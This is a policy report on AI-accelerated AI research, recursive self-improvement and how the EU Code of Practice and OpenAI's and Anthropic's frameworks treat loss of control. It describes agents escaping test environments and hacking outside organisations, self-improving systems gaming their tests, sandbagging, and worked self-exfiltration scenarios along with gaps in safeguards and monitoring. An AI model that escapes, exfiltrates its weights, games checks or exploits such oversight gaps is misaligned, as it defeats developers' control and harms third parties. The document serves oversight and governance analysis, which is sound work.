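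The agents did all the engineering unaided. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. But the authors gave the agents' papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents had started with hypotheses much like the authors' own but dropped them after small, weak tests. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The agents' own automated review never accepted a draft, but they gave too much weight to a more lenient outside tool that recommended accepting early drafts. They responded to serious criticism by adding caveats to their claims instead of changing the design. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same way.

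Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written what they were reading. Kirgis and colleagues also ask how much of the work at a leading AI company is open-ended research. Anthropic thinks fairly little of it is. It says most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and that Claude already does this well.

Anthropic also has some evidence that Claude's judgement is improving. It collected 129 moments at which its researchers had taken a wrong turn and asked models for a better next step. The best model's suggestion beat the researcher's choice in 51% of cases in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026, as judged by another copy of Claude. This is a modest achievement, because the researchers' choices were already known to be poor. On 127 moments where the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the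 time. The claim that AI does a growing share of AI research is well supported for engineering, but the evidence is much weaker for deciding what to investigate.

### Whether progress has sped up

More code does not necessarily mean faster progress. The best outside evidence that it does is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which evaluators spent eleven weeks working with Anthropic's staff and internal data. They measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. The main result, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, is that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed perhaps 80% of the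 current acceleration to AI. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, according to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*.

The size of the effect depends on the method of analysis. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's alternative methods give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including every developer's models gives 1.4. An estimate of 1.1 would mean hardly any acceleration. The blogger thezvi adds in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the pattern is clear only when the data include Anthropic's unreleased models. The public models alone could be read as showing a single jump, with no lasting change of pace.

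Outsiders can't settle the matter, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR also concluded that AI was not yet making highly significant contributions on its own to the most important stages of training. Some acceleration at Anthropic is likely, but it comes from people working with much better tools.

### When the loop could feed itself

Suppose that building a better model takes 12 months and that each later step is *f* times faster than the one before. With *f* = 1.5, the steps take 12 months, 8 months, 5.3 months, 3.6 months and so on. The total time is

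12 × (1 + 1/f + 1/f² + …) = 12f / (f − 1)

which comes to 36 months. However many steps follow the first, they all fit into three years from the start, and the tenth takes less than ten days. With *f* = 1, every step takes 12 months and nothing accelerates. Below 1, progress slows: with *f* = 0.8 the second step takes 15 months and the third almost 19. Small differences matter a great deal here, since *f* = 1.1 gives a total of 11 years and *f* = 2 gives two.

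The value of *f* rises when models speed up research and falls when further improvements get harder. If each model does research twice as fast as the last, but the next improvement takes a third more work, *f* is 2 ÷ (4/3), or 1.5. If the next improvement takes twice the work, *f* is 1. METR's figure of 1.9 compares two periods and does not isolate what each model contributed to the next, so it is not a value of *f*. *From Grind to Grasp* notes that progress can speed up in calendar time even while each improvement gets harder, if more people work in parallel or reuse one another's results.

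The sum leaves out experiments that take a fixed time. If three of the first step's 12 months go on training runs that can't be shortened, only the other nine months shrink in later steps. Ten steps then take about 57 months instead of 35, and every step takes at least three. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, because the parts of a process that haven't sped up limit how fast the whole can go. This has already happened at Anthropic, where human code review became a bottleneck once Claude was writing most of the code.

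The calculation also leaves out computing power. If each new model needs more chips than the last, the loop has to wait for factories and power stations. A constant *f* above 1 would also imply infinitely many improvements in a finite time, which is impossible, so *f* must fall eventually. The important question is how far AI advances before it does.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, try to work out how close the loop is to sustaining itself. By this they mean that AI alone could keep progress accelerating with no growth in staff or computing power. Their condition multiplies three quantities:

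- *The return to research* is how fast algorithms improve relative to the growth of research effort. They put it at about 1, since both have roughly tripled each year.
- *The effect of AI on research* is how much each additional ECI point raises research effort. They have almost no direct evidence on this, so call it *x*.
- *The effect of algorithms on AI* is how much better algorithms raise a model's score. They estimate about 6.5 points for each 2.7-fold gain in efficiency.

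The loop sustains itself if 1 × *x* × 6.5 is greater than 1, which requires *x* to be above about 0.15, meaning that each extra point makes research at least 15% more productive. Cunningham and colleagues compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Over roughly that period, Anthropic's engineers went from no clear benefit to a self-reported fourfold gain. That is about 9% per point, which gives a product of about 0.56, well below 1. The fourfold figure is probably too high, so the true product may be lower.

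They also expect *x* to rise, and newer figures suggest it might have. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic employees who use the company's best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. A doubling would pass the 15% mark if the newer model scored less than about four and a half points higher, but the reported doubling shouldn't be taken at face value, because people tend to overestimate such gains and research effort includes computing as well as labour. Still, the 9% was measured in the recent past, so it gives little reassurance about next year.

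A self-sustaining loop might still last only a while. If training a model involves two costly processes and AI improves only one of them, the other soon accounts for nearly all the cost and the acceleration ends. Some procedures also have little room to improve: one that is 50% efficient can at most double its efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues think AI progress is more likely to accelerate on narrow, easily checked tasks such as coding and mathematics than on everything at once. Revenue could help sustain the loop, since better models bring in money that pays for more chips and data.

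### Testing against a shorter clock

With *f* = 1.5, the fifth step would take about ten weeks. An outside assessment as long as METR's would then take longer than building the next model. Something similar may already be happening. The Indian Express lists three unreleased Anthropic models that finished training in July, August–September and September–October. METR's assessment ran from mid-August to the end of October, so Anthropic probably finished two of the three during that time.

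OpenAI says it cannot assume that progress in safety will keep pace, and that more capable systems can become harder to monitor. On 20 July 2026, after discovering that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure, it temporarily shut down a service it used for training. The safeguards had been too weak for the models already running, even without a runaway self-improvement loop.

One reply is that AI can speed up safety work too. Anthropic found that an automated reviewer would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai website. That is useful, but the reviewer would have missed most of the bugs, and better tools cannot shorten some checks, such as observing how a model behaves over six months of use.

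Developers can also slow down, as OpenAI did when it paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. In August, the company tightened security restrictions on Astra, its most advanced model. In the training workloads OpenAI analysed, the computing used by this class of model fell by 59.2% over the following week. Computing for other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the fall, so the restriction had mostly moved the work to them. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has called for a voluntary slowdown across the industry and for mandatory safety rules (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*).

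### Flaws that pass from model to model

Anthropic describes a possible future in which the rare misalignment in today's models compounds as they build their successors, until people lose control. It reports no experiment on this. The nearest evidence comes from small self-improving systems, several of which learned to cheat on the tests meant to guide them. 卡皮巴拉在硅谷 reports that the Darwin Gödel Machine bypassed a check for made-up output, and that AIDE² produced speed-ups that weren't real. An early example is EURISKO, a self-modifying program from 1981 that, according to 虎嗅网, learned to put false entries in its list of who had discovered what.

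In these cases the system found a gap between the score and what its designers wanted, and the loop rewarded it for doing so. Selection tends to remove flaws that lower the score and keep those that no test measures. Hidden tests and private scoring work better than telling the system not to cheat, though in AIDE² hidden tests only reduced cheating. None of this shows that a large model would pass its goals on to a successor, because the flaw would have to survive a new training run, new data and whatever checks people still carry out.

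Kirgis and colleagues provide some contrary evidence. They read the agents' logs and found no significant reward hacking, in the sense of hiding or misrepresenting experiments. The agents gave up their more marketable claims when the data contradicted them. But they also made the honest mistake of presenting negative results from weak experiments as substantive findings. An agent that did this while checking a new model for deception would wrongly reassure the developer that there was none. Such mistakes can corrupt safety work without any hidden goals, and they are a better-supported reason for concern than inherited misalignment.

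### Why a threshold before any harm

In the worked example, the first two steps take 20 of the 36 months, and progress during them looks fast but ordinary. All the later steps happen in the last 16 months, so a developer who waited for visible harm would have little time left to respond.

Autonomous self-improvement is worth monitoring even though some experts dismiss the idea. Peter Bentley, a professor of digital biology at University College London, calls it nonsense that an AI will magically start producing ever better AIs on its own, as elDiarioAR's *¿Puede la IA crearse a sí misma?* reports. He argues that programs have tuned themselves through feedback for decades, and that continuous improvement would also require better hardware and demanding tests in the real world. These are good reasons to expect slower self-improvement but weaker reasons not to watch for it, because the estimated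 odds of a sharp acceleration are too high to ignore. In an August 2025 survey that Cunningham and colleagues cite, AI experts gave a median 20% chance that growth in effective compute, which combines computing power with better algorithms, would triple its pace by 2029, and experienced forecasters gave 8%.

Deciding what the threshold should measure is harder. Fully automated research need not accelerate at all if ideas get harder to find fast enough, contrary to Good's assumption that machines able to do the research would inevitably set off an intelligence explosion. A threshold based on automation could therefore stop useful work, including safety research, for no benefit. A threshold based on acceleration can be applied only after the acceleration has happened, and even then the acceleration can be measured only roughly. METR's range of 1.1 to 2.9 includes values above and below a limit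 set at twice the old pace, although Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, reads the findings as showing that Anthropic has already crossed one of Anthropic's own thresholds.

Better data would help, and Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish how fast their algorithms improve, how they divide research spending between people and computing, and what share of technical advances AI produces. Until they do, the argument supports measuring the capability early and preparing safeguards for it more than it supports an automatic halt at any particular numerical threshold.

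### A hazard, a cause or a multiplier

OpenAI's framework makes self-improvement a separate category, while the EU Code includes it among the sources of loss of control. This choice affects what a developer has to do.

If self-improvement is a hazard in its own right, it can cause harm even when every model follows instructions. Cunningham and colleagues expect a rapid acceleration to disrupt jobs faster than people can adjust, outpace institutions, and give one company or government capabilities far beyond anyone else's. A framework built on this view needs a threshold for the level of automation or the pace of progress, regardless of the models' tendencies. Its main safeguards would be slowing down and telling outsiders what is happening, because monitoring an obedient model more closely doesn't reduce these harms.

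If self-improvement is treated as a cause of loss of control, the developer has to show that people can still direct, modify and shut down the systems doing the research. This requires testing how those systems tend to behave, preventing them from interfering with the tests, and ensuring that people can review their work in time. A company whose AI did all its research under effective human control would meet this standard, no matter how fast the company moved or how much power it gained.

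If self-improvement is a multiplier, it brings every other danger closer without adding a separate harm. If the pace of progress doubled, a developer that tests for biological and cyber risks every six months would go a year's worth of progress at the old rate between tests. On this view, a framework needs no special threshold for self-improvement, but it should schedule tests by gains in capability instead of at fixed intervals and leave a wider margin below every other threshold.

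The evidence is strongest for treating self-improvement as a multiplier, because that view requires only a moderate speed-up, not a self-sustaining loop. The case for self-improvement as a cause of loss of control rests on flaws that researchers have seen in small systems and fear will appear in large ones. The wider social harms are plausible, but a developer can do little about most of them except slow down. A separate category for self-improvement is still useful in practice, because a developer that treats it only as a multiplier needs to know how fast progress is going. Unless a rule requires the developer to measure that, it may not find out until it has passed several other thresholds.

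## What the EU Code of Practice requires

The EU Code treats self-improvement as a possible cause of loss of control, so a company that signs it deals with both hazards through one set of duties, in the chapter on safety and security. The Code's other two chapters, on transparency and copyright, apply to all general-purpose models but have little to do with either hazard.

### The law behind the Code

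The EU AI Act's *Recital 110* describes the systemic risks lawmakers had in mind, including major accidents, disruption of critical sectors and serious consequences for public health. (A recital is an introductory paragraph that helps people interpret a law but creates no duties of its own.) The recital says these risks increase with a model's capabilities and reach, can arise throughout the model's life, and depend partly on its autonomy and the tools it can use. A model would need some autonomy and some tools to get out of control. That risks can arise at any stage of a model's life is a reason to apply the rules before release as well as after.

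The Commission appointed independent experts to turn this into practical rules. Digital Watch's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists three working groups on systemic risk, one each for risk assessment, technical safeguards and governance. Developers, academics and civil society groups also took part, according to the Future of Life Institute's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*. After nine months and several drafts, the Commission published the Code on 10 July 2025.

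The chairs of these groups admitted to "difficult trade-offs" in a statement that the Future of Life Institute reproduces. They also asked the Commission to review the text regularly, for example every two years, and to allow emergency changes in rare cases. Developers can rely on the Code until European standards replace it, in August 2027 or later.

Some of the Code's 21 signatories probably sell no models that this chapter covers, since the chairs expected only 5 to 15 companies to have models with systemic risk. Meta and the Chinese developer DeepSeek are not signatories, but Article 55 of the Act would still bind either company if it sold such a model in the EU.

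The signatories also belong to a taskforce chaired by the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules for general-purpose models. At the taskforce's meeting on 17 July 2026, the AI Office discussed how information about real-world use could supplement tests before release, according to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*.

### Duties and examples

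A signatory must do whatever follows the words "Signatories will". Phrases like "e.g." and "such as" introduce examples, which it may ignore if it has something better. But Samwald and colleagues define "including" in their glossary as marking the minimum that a duty covers. For instance, a signatory must decide which attackers its security should stop, "including" insiders, so it can't leave insiders out.

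Many of the duties also depend on the terms "appropriate" and "state of the art". Signatories have some discretion to decide what is "appropriate", but the AI Office can disagree with their choices. The glossary defines "state of the art" as the forefront of research, governance and technology, beyond what developers already accept as best practice. A duty to use state-of-the-art tests therefore becomes stricter as the tests improve, even if the Code is not amended.

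| Commitment | Compulsory | Optional or only an example |
|---|---|---|
| 2. Identify risks | Assess loss of control; write risk scenarios | The number of scenarios and their detail, if appropriate |
| 3. Analyse risks | Thorough model evaluations; an estimate of probability and severity | Red-teaming, simulations and other particular methods |
| 4. Decide on acceptance | Measurable tiers based on capability; a safety margin | Adding propensity to the tiers |
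| 5. Safety | Safeguards that withstand attempts to defeat them | Every particular safeguard |
| 6. Security | Lower the risk of self-exfiltration | Sandboxes, if something else works as well |
| 7. Model Report | The model's use in building or overseeing other models; plans for the next six months | Less legible reasoning, as an instance of a change to report |
| 9. Incidents | An initial report on self-exfiltration within five days | Particular ways of finding out about incidents |

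### Identifying the risk

Loss of control is one of four "specified" risks, along with harmful manipulation, large-scale cyberattacks, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A signatory must assess these four even if it thinks its model is harmless. For other dangers, it first decides whether the model poses a systemic risk.

Appendix 1.3 lists factors that could give rise to a systemic risk. The capabilities include evading human oversight, self-replication, self-improvement, automating AI research and development, and detecting when someone is testing the model. The propensities include power-seeking and colluding with other models. The affordances include weak security, little human oversight, and access to tools and computing power. Signatories must consult this list when they look for risks, but the Code does not require a separate threshold for any factor, including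 the automation of AI research.

The Code may still cover some of the wider harms of fast self-improvement through Appendix 1.1, which gives examples of risks that a signatory must consider when it compiles its own list. These include concentration of power and threats to economic security. If a developer concluded that automated research would give it far too much power, it would have to treat this as a systemic risk. But the developer makes that judgement about itself and has little reason to reach that conclusion.

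For each risk, the signatory then writes scenarios and works out how each could come about. Suppose a developer is about to sell a coding model that its own researchers already use to write training code. In one scenario, the model copies its weights to a rented server. For that to happen in a given year, the model must try, obtain credentials that can read the weights, and send the weights out unnoticed. If the developer put the chance of an attempt at 10%, the chance of then getting the credentials at 20%, and the chance of then getting the weights out at 25%, the total would be

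0.10 × 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.005

or 0.5% a year. The developer can test the second and third steps in a simulated network. The first number is little more than a guess, since it concerns what the model would do when it believes nobody is testing it. If the true figure were 50%, the total would be 2.5%.

The Code also accepts words such as "unlikely" in place of numbers. Using them is more honest when the evidence is this thin, but they are harder to check because nobody can say which later events would prove "unlikely" wrong.

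### Testing the model

Measure 3.2 requires tests of a model's "capabilities, propensities, affordances, and/or effects". The methods must also be appropriate for the risk, so a developer could hardly defend a study of loss of control that ignored what the model tends to do, even though the "or", read literally, allows testing capabilities alone. Some of the testing must be open-ended, so that testers can find behaviour they weren't looking for.

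The EU Code of Practice requires signatories to minimise under-elicitation, where tests fail to bring out everything a model can do, and deception by the model, such as sandbagging, where it deliberately does worse on a test than it could. Testers must be at least as good at drawing out the model's capabilities as the people who might misuse it, and must give it the tools it is likely to have in use. The requirement about tools is more relevant to loss of control. A coding model that seems harmless when it answers questions one at a time may be able to do much more with a command line, a memory and eight hours to work. If researchers will use it with those tools and that much time, testers must provide the same.

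The Code doesn't specify a method for detecting sandbagging. It mentions fine-tuning (further training) as one way to improve elicitation in general. Fine-tuning that rewards a model for succeeding at the dangerous task may bring out an ability it had been holding back. Whether this works reliably is an empirical question. The Code requires the best available techniques, but that doesn't guarantee that any of them is good enough.

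Where appropriate, the signatory must also give testers the version of the model with the fewest safeguards and let them read its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. The Code suggests that giving testers at least 20 business days is appropriate for most risks and methods.

Signatories must also have independent outsiders test the model, with two exemptions. The first applies when a signatory searched early for qualified evaluators and found none. The signatory must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The second applies when a model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with an earlier one. To qualify, the new model must raise no materially different risk scenario, score no higher on relevant benchmarks apart from negligible or harmless differences, and have no known differences that would materially increase the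 risk.

The second exemption makes more sense for biological weapons than for loss of control. A model that knows no more biology than its predecessor probably gives a terrorist no more help. But a new round of training could make a model more inclined to resist instructions without raising any benchmark score, and the signatory would lose the exemption only if it knew about that change or could reasonably foresee it. The earlier model may also never have had the Code's full assessment, because any model sold before 10 July 2025 can serve as the reference if the signatory knows it well enough and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable.

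After release, signatories must give outside evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards, again unless the model counts as similarly safe. Signatories may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and can normally delay publication of their findings by no more than 30 business days. Without these protections, a developer could choose only evaluators who were unlikely to embarrass it.

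### Setting tiers and deciding whether to proceed

The signatory must then state how much risk it will accept. For loss of control, one of the four specified risks, it must use systemic risk tiers. It can use other criteria for risks outside those four if tiers don't suit them. The tiers must be measurable and based on capability, and must include at least one that the model has not reached.

The developer of the coding model might choose these tiers:

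1. The model can carry out single steps of copying itself, such as setting up a server.
2. It can complete the whole sequence in a test network with ordinary security.
3. It can do so in a replica of the company's own network without setting off an alarm.

To make the second tier measurable, the developer could define it as success in at least 50% of attempts. A model that succeeds in 35% is below that threshold, but Measure 4.1 requires a safety margin for, among other things, weak elicitation and improvements after the assessment. If better instructions raised earlier models' scores by 10 percentage points and new tools added another 10, the developer should assume this model could reach 55% and treat it as having passed the second tier. The Code doesn't specify the size of the margin, so another developer might add five points and treat the same model as safe.

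The framework must describe in general terms which safeguards each tier would require. It must also forecast when the company will have a model beyond the highest tier its models have reached. For example, the company might estimate a 30% chance within six months and a 70% chance within a year. These forecasts are especially useful for self-improvement, because a company that expects its own agents to speed up its research has to include that in the estimate or explain why it hasn't. The AI Office can also compare the forecasts with what happens later.

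If the risk is unacceptable, or soon will be, the signatory must keep the model off the market, or restrict or withdraw it as necessary, while improving the safeguards. Passing a tier does not in itself require a halt. A signatory whose model passed all three tiers would have to define a fourth and explain why the existing safeguards, or better ones, were enough.

### Whether a developer can set its tiers too high

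The text would allow a developer to replace the second tier above with "the model survives outside the company for a year despite a determined effort to remove it". The model would be unlikely to reach this tier, so the developer would meet the requirement for a tier that has not been reached, but any model that could reach it would already be far beyond control.

The developer would still have to justify its tiers. Measure 4.1 requires it to explain how they keep each risk acceptable, and a tier reached only after the disaster can't do that. The tiers also have to be measurable, which rules out one based on whether a model would survive for a year on the open internet, because no safe test could show that. The AI Office must receive the unredacted framework within five business days of the developer approving it. The developer must reassess the framework at least once a year, and sooner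 if, for example, a serious incident suggests that the risk is no longer acceptable.

These checks would probably catch an absurd tier, but they are much less likely to catch one chosen for convenience. For example, a developer might set its second tier at 70% rather than 50% because its next model would probably score 60%, and it could give a respectable technical reason for either number. The Code contains no example tier for loss of control to compare with the developer's choice.

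The AI Office can read all the signatories' frameworks side by side. If four developers require extra safeguards at 50% and a fifth at 70%, the Office can ask the fifth to explain. Outsiders may not be able to make this comparison, because signatories publish only summaries, and only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. How much the first weak point matters therefore depends on whether the AI Office has the staff and the will to argue about details.

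Tiers based only on capability raise a further difficulty specific to this hazard. They would treat two second-tier models as equally dangerous even if one tried to copy itself in three of 1,000 test runs and the other never did. The signatory must consider all its evidence in the final decision, so it can't ignore the three attempts, but it can decide how much they count. Adding propensity to the tiers would settle this before anyone knew which model the decision would delay.

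### Safeguards against a model that acts on its own

Measure 5.1 requires safeguards that remain effective under pressure, for instance when someone tries to trick the model or retrains it to remove its restrictions. The eight examples that follow are only suggestions. Several of them, such as training the model to refuse requests and giving access to vetted users first, mainly address misuse. Three have more to do with loss of control:

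- removing training data that might teach a model to write out reasoning that does not reflect how it reached its answer;
- identification and incident monitoring for AI agents that deal with one another;
- defences against a model's ability to undermine its other safeguards.

None of the eight is a way to shut a model down, which is odd because the Code defines loss of control partly as losing that ability. A signatory with no way to stop its own agents would struggle to argue that its safeguards were appropriate. But a signatory could satisfy the Code's wording without ever testing how quickly it can stop its agents.

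The security rules are more specific. Appendix 4.4, which covers insider threats, requires signatories to reduce the risk that a model exfiltrates its own weights or sabotages the company's work. It lists a sandbox as the measure against self-exfiltration. Signatories can use another measure that achieves the same objective, but they have to justify the choice to the AI Office.

Other listed measures were presumably written to stop thieves but would also hinder a model trying to send out its own weights. They include a register of every device that holds the weights, alerts when someone copies them to a device the company doesn't manage, and limits on how fast data can leave. If the weights take up one terabyte and the limit is one megabyte per second, sending them out takes more than 11 days, which gives staff time to notice.

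The Code's listed measure against sabotage is to check training data for signs of tampering. This would help if an agent corrupted the data for its successor, but it would miss an agent that influenced the next model through the training code it writes, the results it grades or the safety tests it edits.

A model is exempt from all these security duties if it is less capable than one that anybody can download. This makes sense for theft, since a thief gains nothing by stealing a model worse than a free one. It is a weaker reason to omit a sandbox, because an escaped agent can delete files or attack other companies even if its weights are worthless to a thief. Only the general duty in Measure 5.1 would then apply.

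### Reports and deadlines

A signatory must send the AI Office a Model Report before it sells a model. The report must justify the decision to proceed and describe the conditions under which that justification would fail. It must also include all relevant test results and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The AI Office can check the samples for signs that don't appear in a score, such as a model remarking in its reasoning that it is probably being tested.

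Three of the required contents relate to self-improvement. Measure 7.1 requires the company to describe how it uses the model, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. Measure 7.3 requires it to describe how it plans to develop the model further over the next six months, including by using other AI systems. Measure 7.5 covers any development that materially changes the risks. One of its examples is a chain of thought that has become harder for people to read. Developers rely on reading the chain of thought to monitor their agents.

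A signatory could meet the first two requirements in a few general sentences. It would have to disclose that its agents write most of its training code, but not how much faster its research has become as a result. An acceleration like the one METR estimated at Anthropic might count as a material change under Measure 7.5, but the Code does not list it as an example, and the signatory makes the initial decision about whether it counts.

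The report is due by the release date, but the AI Office can allow a company acting in good faith up to 15 more business days. In the meantime, the company must give its reasons for proceeding and describe any material changes in risk. It can leave the description of how it uses the model to build other models for the full report.

Companies must update the report when something seriously undermines its reasoning, and at least every six months for their most capable models, with a few exceptions. They must also assign responsibility for risks at every level of the organisation. They can do this by, for example, appointing a risk executive who has no responsibility for research or products. The Code requires companies to explain who manages serious incidents, but does not list the power to order a pause as a separate responsibility. Carlucci and colleagues found the same omission in the published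 rules they studied.

The Code of Practice sets deadlines for reporting incidents according to the harm. A signatory has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. Self-exfiltration counts as a cybersecurity breach, so the five-day deadline applies. The signatory must then send updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

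The five days begin when the company becomes aware that its model was involved. If a model copied itself in March and nobody noticed until June, the report would be due in June. A failed attempt by a model to copy its weights would generally count as a near miss, for which the Code sets no deadline. Near misses can still oblige the company to revise its Model Report or its framework. They may be the best evidence available about a hazard that has not yet caused a catastrophe, so a faster way to report them to the AI Office would be useful.

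### Models that stay inside the company

The second weak point is that a signatory can use lighter tests while it is developing a model. It must carry out the full assessment, with thorough elicitation and outside evaluators, at least before it puts the model on the market. Earlier in development it must keep assessing the model, but those tests don't have to meet the same standards.

Suppose a developer finishes training a model in January, gives it to its own researchers in February and releases it in June. The full assessment could take place in May. Between February and May, agents running on the model might be writing training code and reading results on the company's most sensitive machines, when the model has undergone only automated tests. If self-improvement leads to loss of control, it could well begin in those months.

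Before June, the developer would still have to protect the unreleased weights, track and report serious incidents, and go ahead with development or use only if the risks are acceptable. It must also choose when to run the lighter tests and justify those choices. The Code suggests testing when the model's access changes, so it would be natural to test an agent when giving it permission to alter training runs. Poor results can lead to an early full assessment. But a quick automated test is a weak basis for judging whether a risk is acceptable, particularly if the model can recognise tests.

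A company might never have to complete the full assessment for a model it never intends to sell. The glossary partly closes this gap by counting all versions of a model together, including the most advanced version and those with few safeguards. An internal model is probably covered if it is a more heavily trained version of one already on sale, but probably not if the company trained it separately. The Code's opening recitals refer to development "before and after a model has been placed on the market", which suggests that the Code was written for models that eventually go on sale.

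The recitals also require the Code to be interpreted in light of its purpose, which is to assess and reduce systemic risk. The AI Office could use this to argue for full assessment of any model that does important research inside a company. That argument would be reasonable, but a voluntary code can't extend the scope of the AI Act. The timing problem is therefore more serious than the freedom to set tiers, because the AI Office can object to a badly chosen tier but may have no legal basis for demanding a full assessment of a model that is not for sale.

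### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office's powers over developers took effect on 2 August 2026. It can request information, test models itself, demand corrections and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the AI Office can evaluate models before release, which would help with the timing problem for any model on its way to the market.

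The AI Office needs staff to use these powers, and the chairs had asked for 100 in its safety unit and 200 for the Act as a whole. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reports that the Commission added 38 people to monitor AI companies, and that it can interview company staff during an investigation. Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* notes that a panel of 60 independent experts supports the office, with the Oxford computer scientist Alessandro Abate as lead scientific adviser. The Commission also opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers, which the chairs had recommended. Such a channel could help because employees may be the only people outside management who know how a company uses its unreleased models.

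The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August and reports that developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August and describes two sets of requests. One went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. The other covered security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release, all of which matter for loss of control.

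In October, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, revealed that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests on the same safety subjects. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) linked the requests to events that summer, when an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

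Officials confirmed in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that both companies had told the Commission about these incidents before the public knew. But the AI Office judged the documents the companies volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of the Euronews report. Despite the early notice, the office still needed its formal powers to get the detail.

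Virkkunen insisted that "AI must remain under human direction, oversight and control", but the Act may not give her office the power to enforce this in these two cases. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers disagree about how far the Act reaches. Based on the Code's text, a company could argue that the model involved was not yet on the EU market, because the agents were still in testing when they attacked other organisations. The AI Office could reply that the model was a version of one already on sale, or that the company was preparing it for sale.

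If a company's reply to a request from the AI Office is inadequate, Article 92 of the Act allows the office to evaluate the model itself, provided the model falls under the Act. The office could then test directly for the abilities that the Code lists as sources of loss of control, without relying on the tiers that the company chose.

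## Company thresholds for AI that improves AI

The EU Code lets developers choose their own tiers and doesn't require one for automated AI research, so in practice each developer decides how much its models may speed up its research before it has to act. OpenAI's thresholds are the most detailed and have drawn pointed criticism. Anthropic has used a lower threshold for acceleration, and Google DeepMind's threshold doesn't specify a number.

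### Which OpenAI text applies

Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, dated 15 April 2025, took self-improvement out of "model autonomy" and made it a tracked category, next to biological and chemical weapons and cybersecurity. OpenAI tracks a capability only if it meets five criteria:

- There is a plausible route from the capability to harm.
- The company can build tests that follow the danger closely.
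- The harm would be severe, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
- Nobody could have caused it in the same way with the tools of 2021.
- The harm would be immediate or impossible to put right.

OpenAI separated self-improvement from the rest of autonomy because a rapid acceleration would be hard to track and could have consequences that nobody can predict or undo. Self-improvement also needs different tests from those for a model that copies itself.

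On 18 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company had concluded that the document, most of which dated from 2023, no longer fitted the systems it was building. OpenAI does not appear to have published the new text by the start of December. Its 18 November statement, *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), describes new practices such as safety cases (structured, evidence-backed arguments that a model is safe enough) and a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, or from internal use to customers. But the company's most recent published findings on self-improvement, from September, still use the April 2025 levels.

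OpenAI's second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, is its official framework under California law and the public summary of its framework under the EU Code. It puts self-improvement under loss of control and grades models in three tiers. A tier 2 model is roughly as good as a human expert at long, complex tasks and can reliably evade detection. The tier definitions don't include the pace of research.

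This could matter if OpenAI ever ignored its own limit on the pace of research. California law requires OpenAI to follow its governance framework, so breaking a promise that appears only in the Preparedness Framework might embarrass the company without violating that requirement. The two documents also differ on internal deployment. The Preparedness Framework covers important agents that only OpenAI's staff use, if they substantially advance what AI can do. The governance framework covers internal use only "in some cases", for risks from models that get around oversight.

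### The High level

A model reaches the High level if its effect is "equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with what those researchers had in 2024. OpenAI sees this as a sign that self-improvement may be starting to accelerate. By then, it wants to have made significant progress on the large investments in safety research, operations and security that the next level would require.

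The only specific requirement at this level is better security. The High level for cybersecurity also requires safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal deployment. Self-improvement has no matching rule, which is odd because a model that works like a research engineer will do much of its work inside the company.

OpenAI decides in stages whether a model has reached the level. It first runs automated tests, each with an "indicative threshold" set in advance. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of OpenAI leaders, then reviews the results. The group can decide whether the model has reached the level, or ask for a closer study, for example by outside experts. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, and a board committee oversees it.

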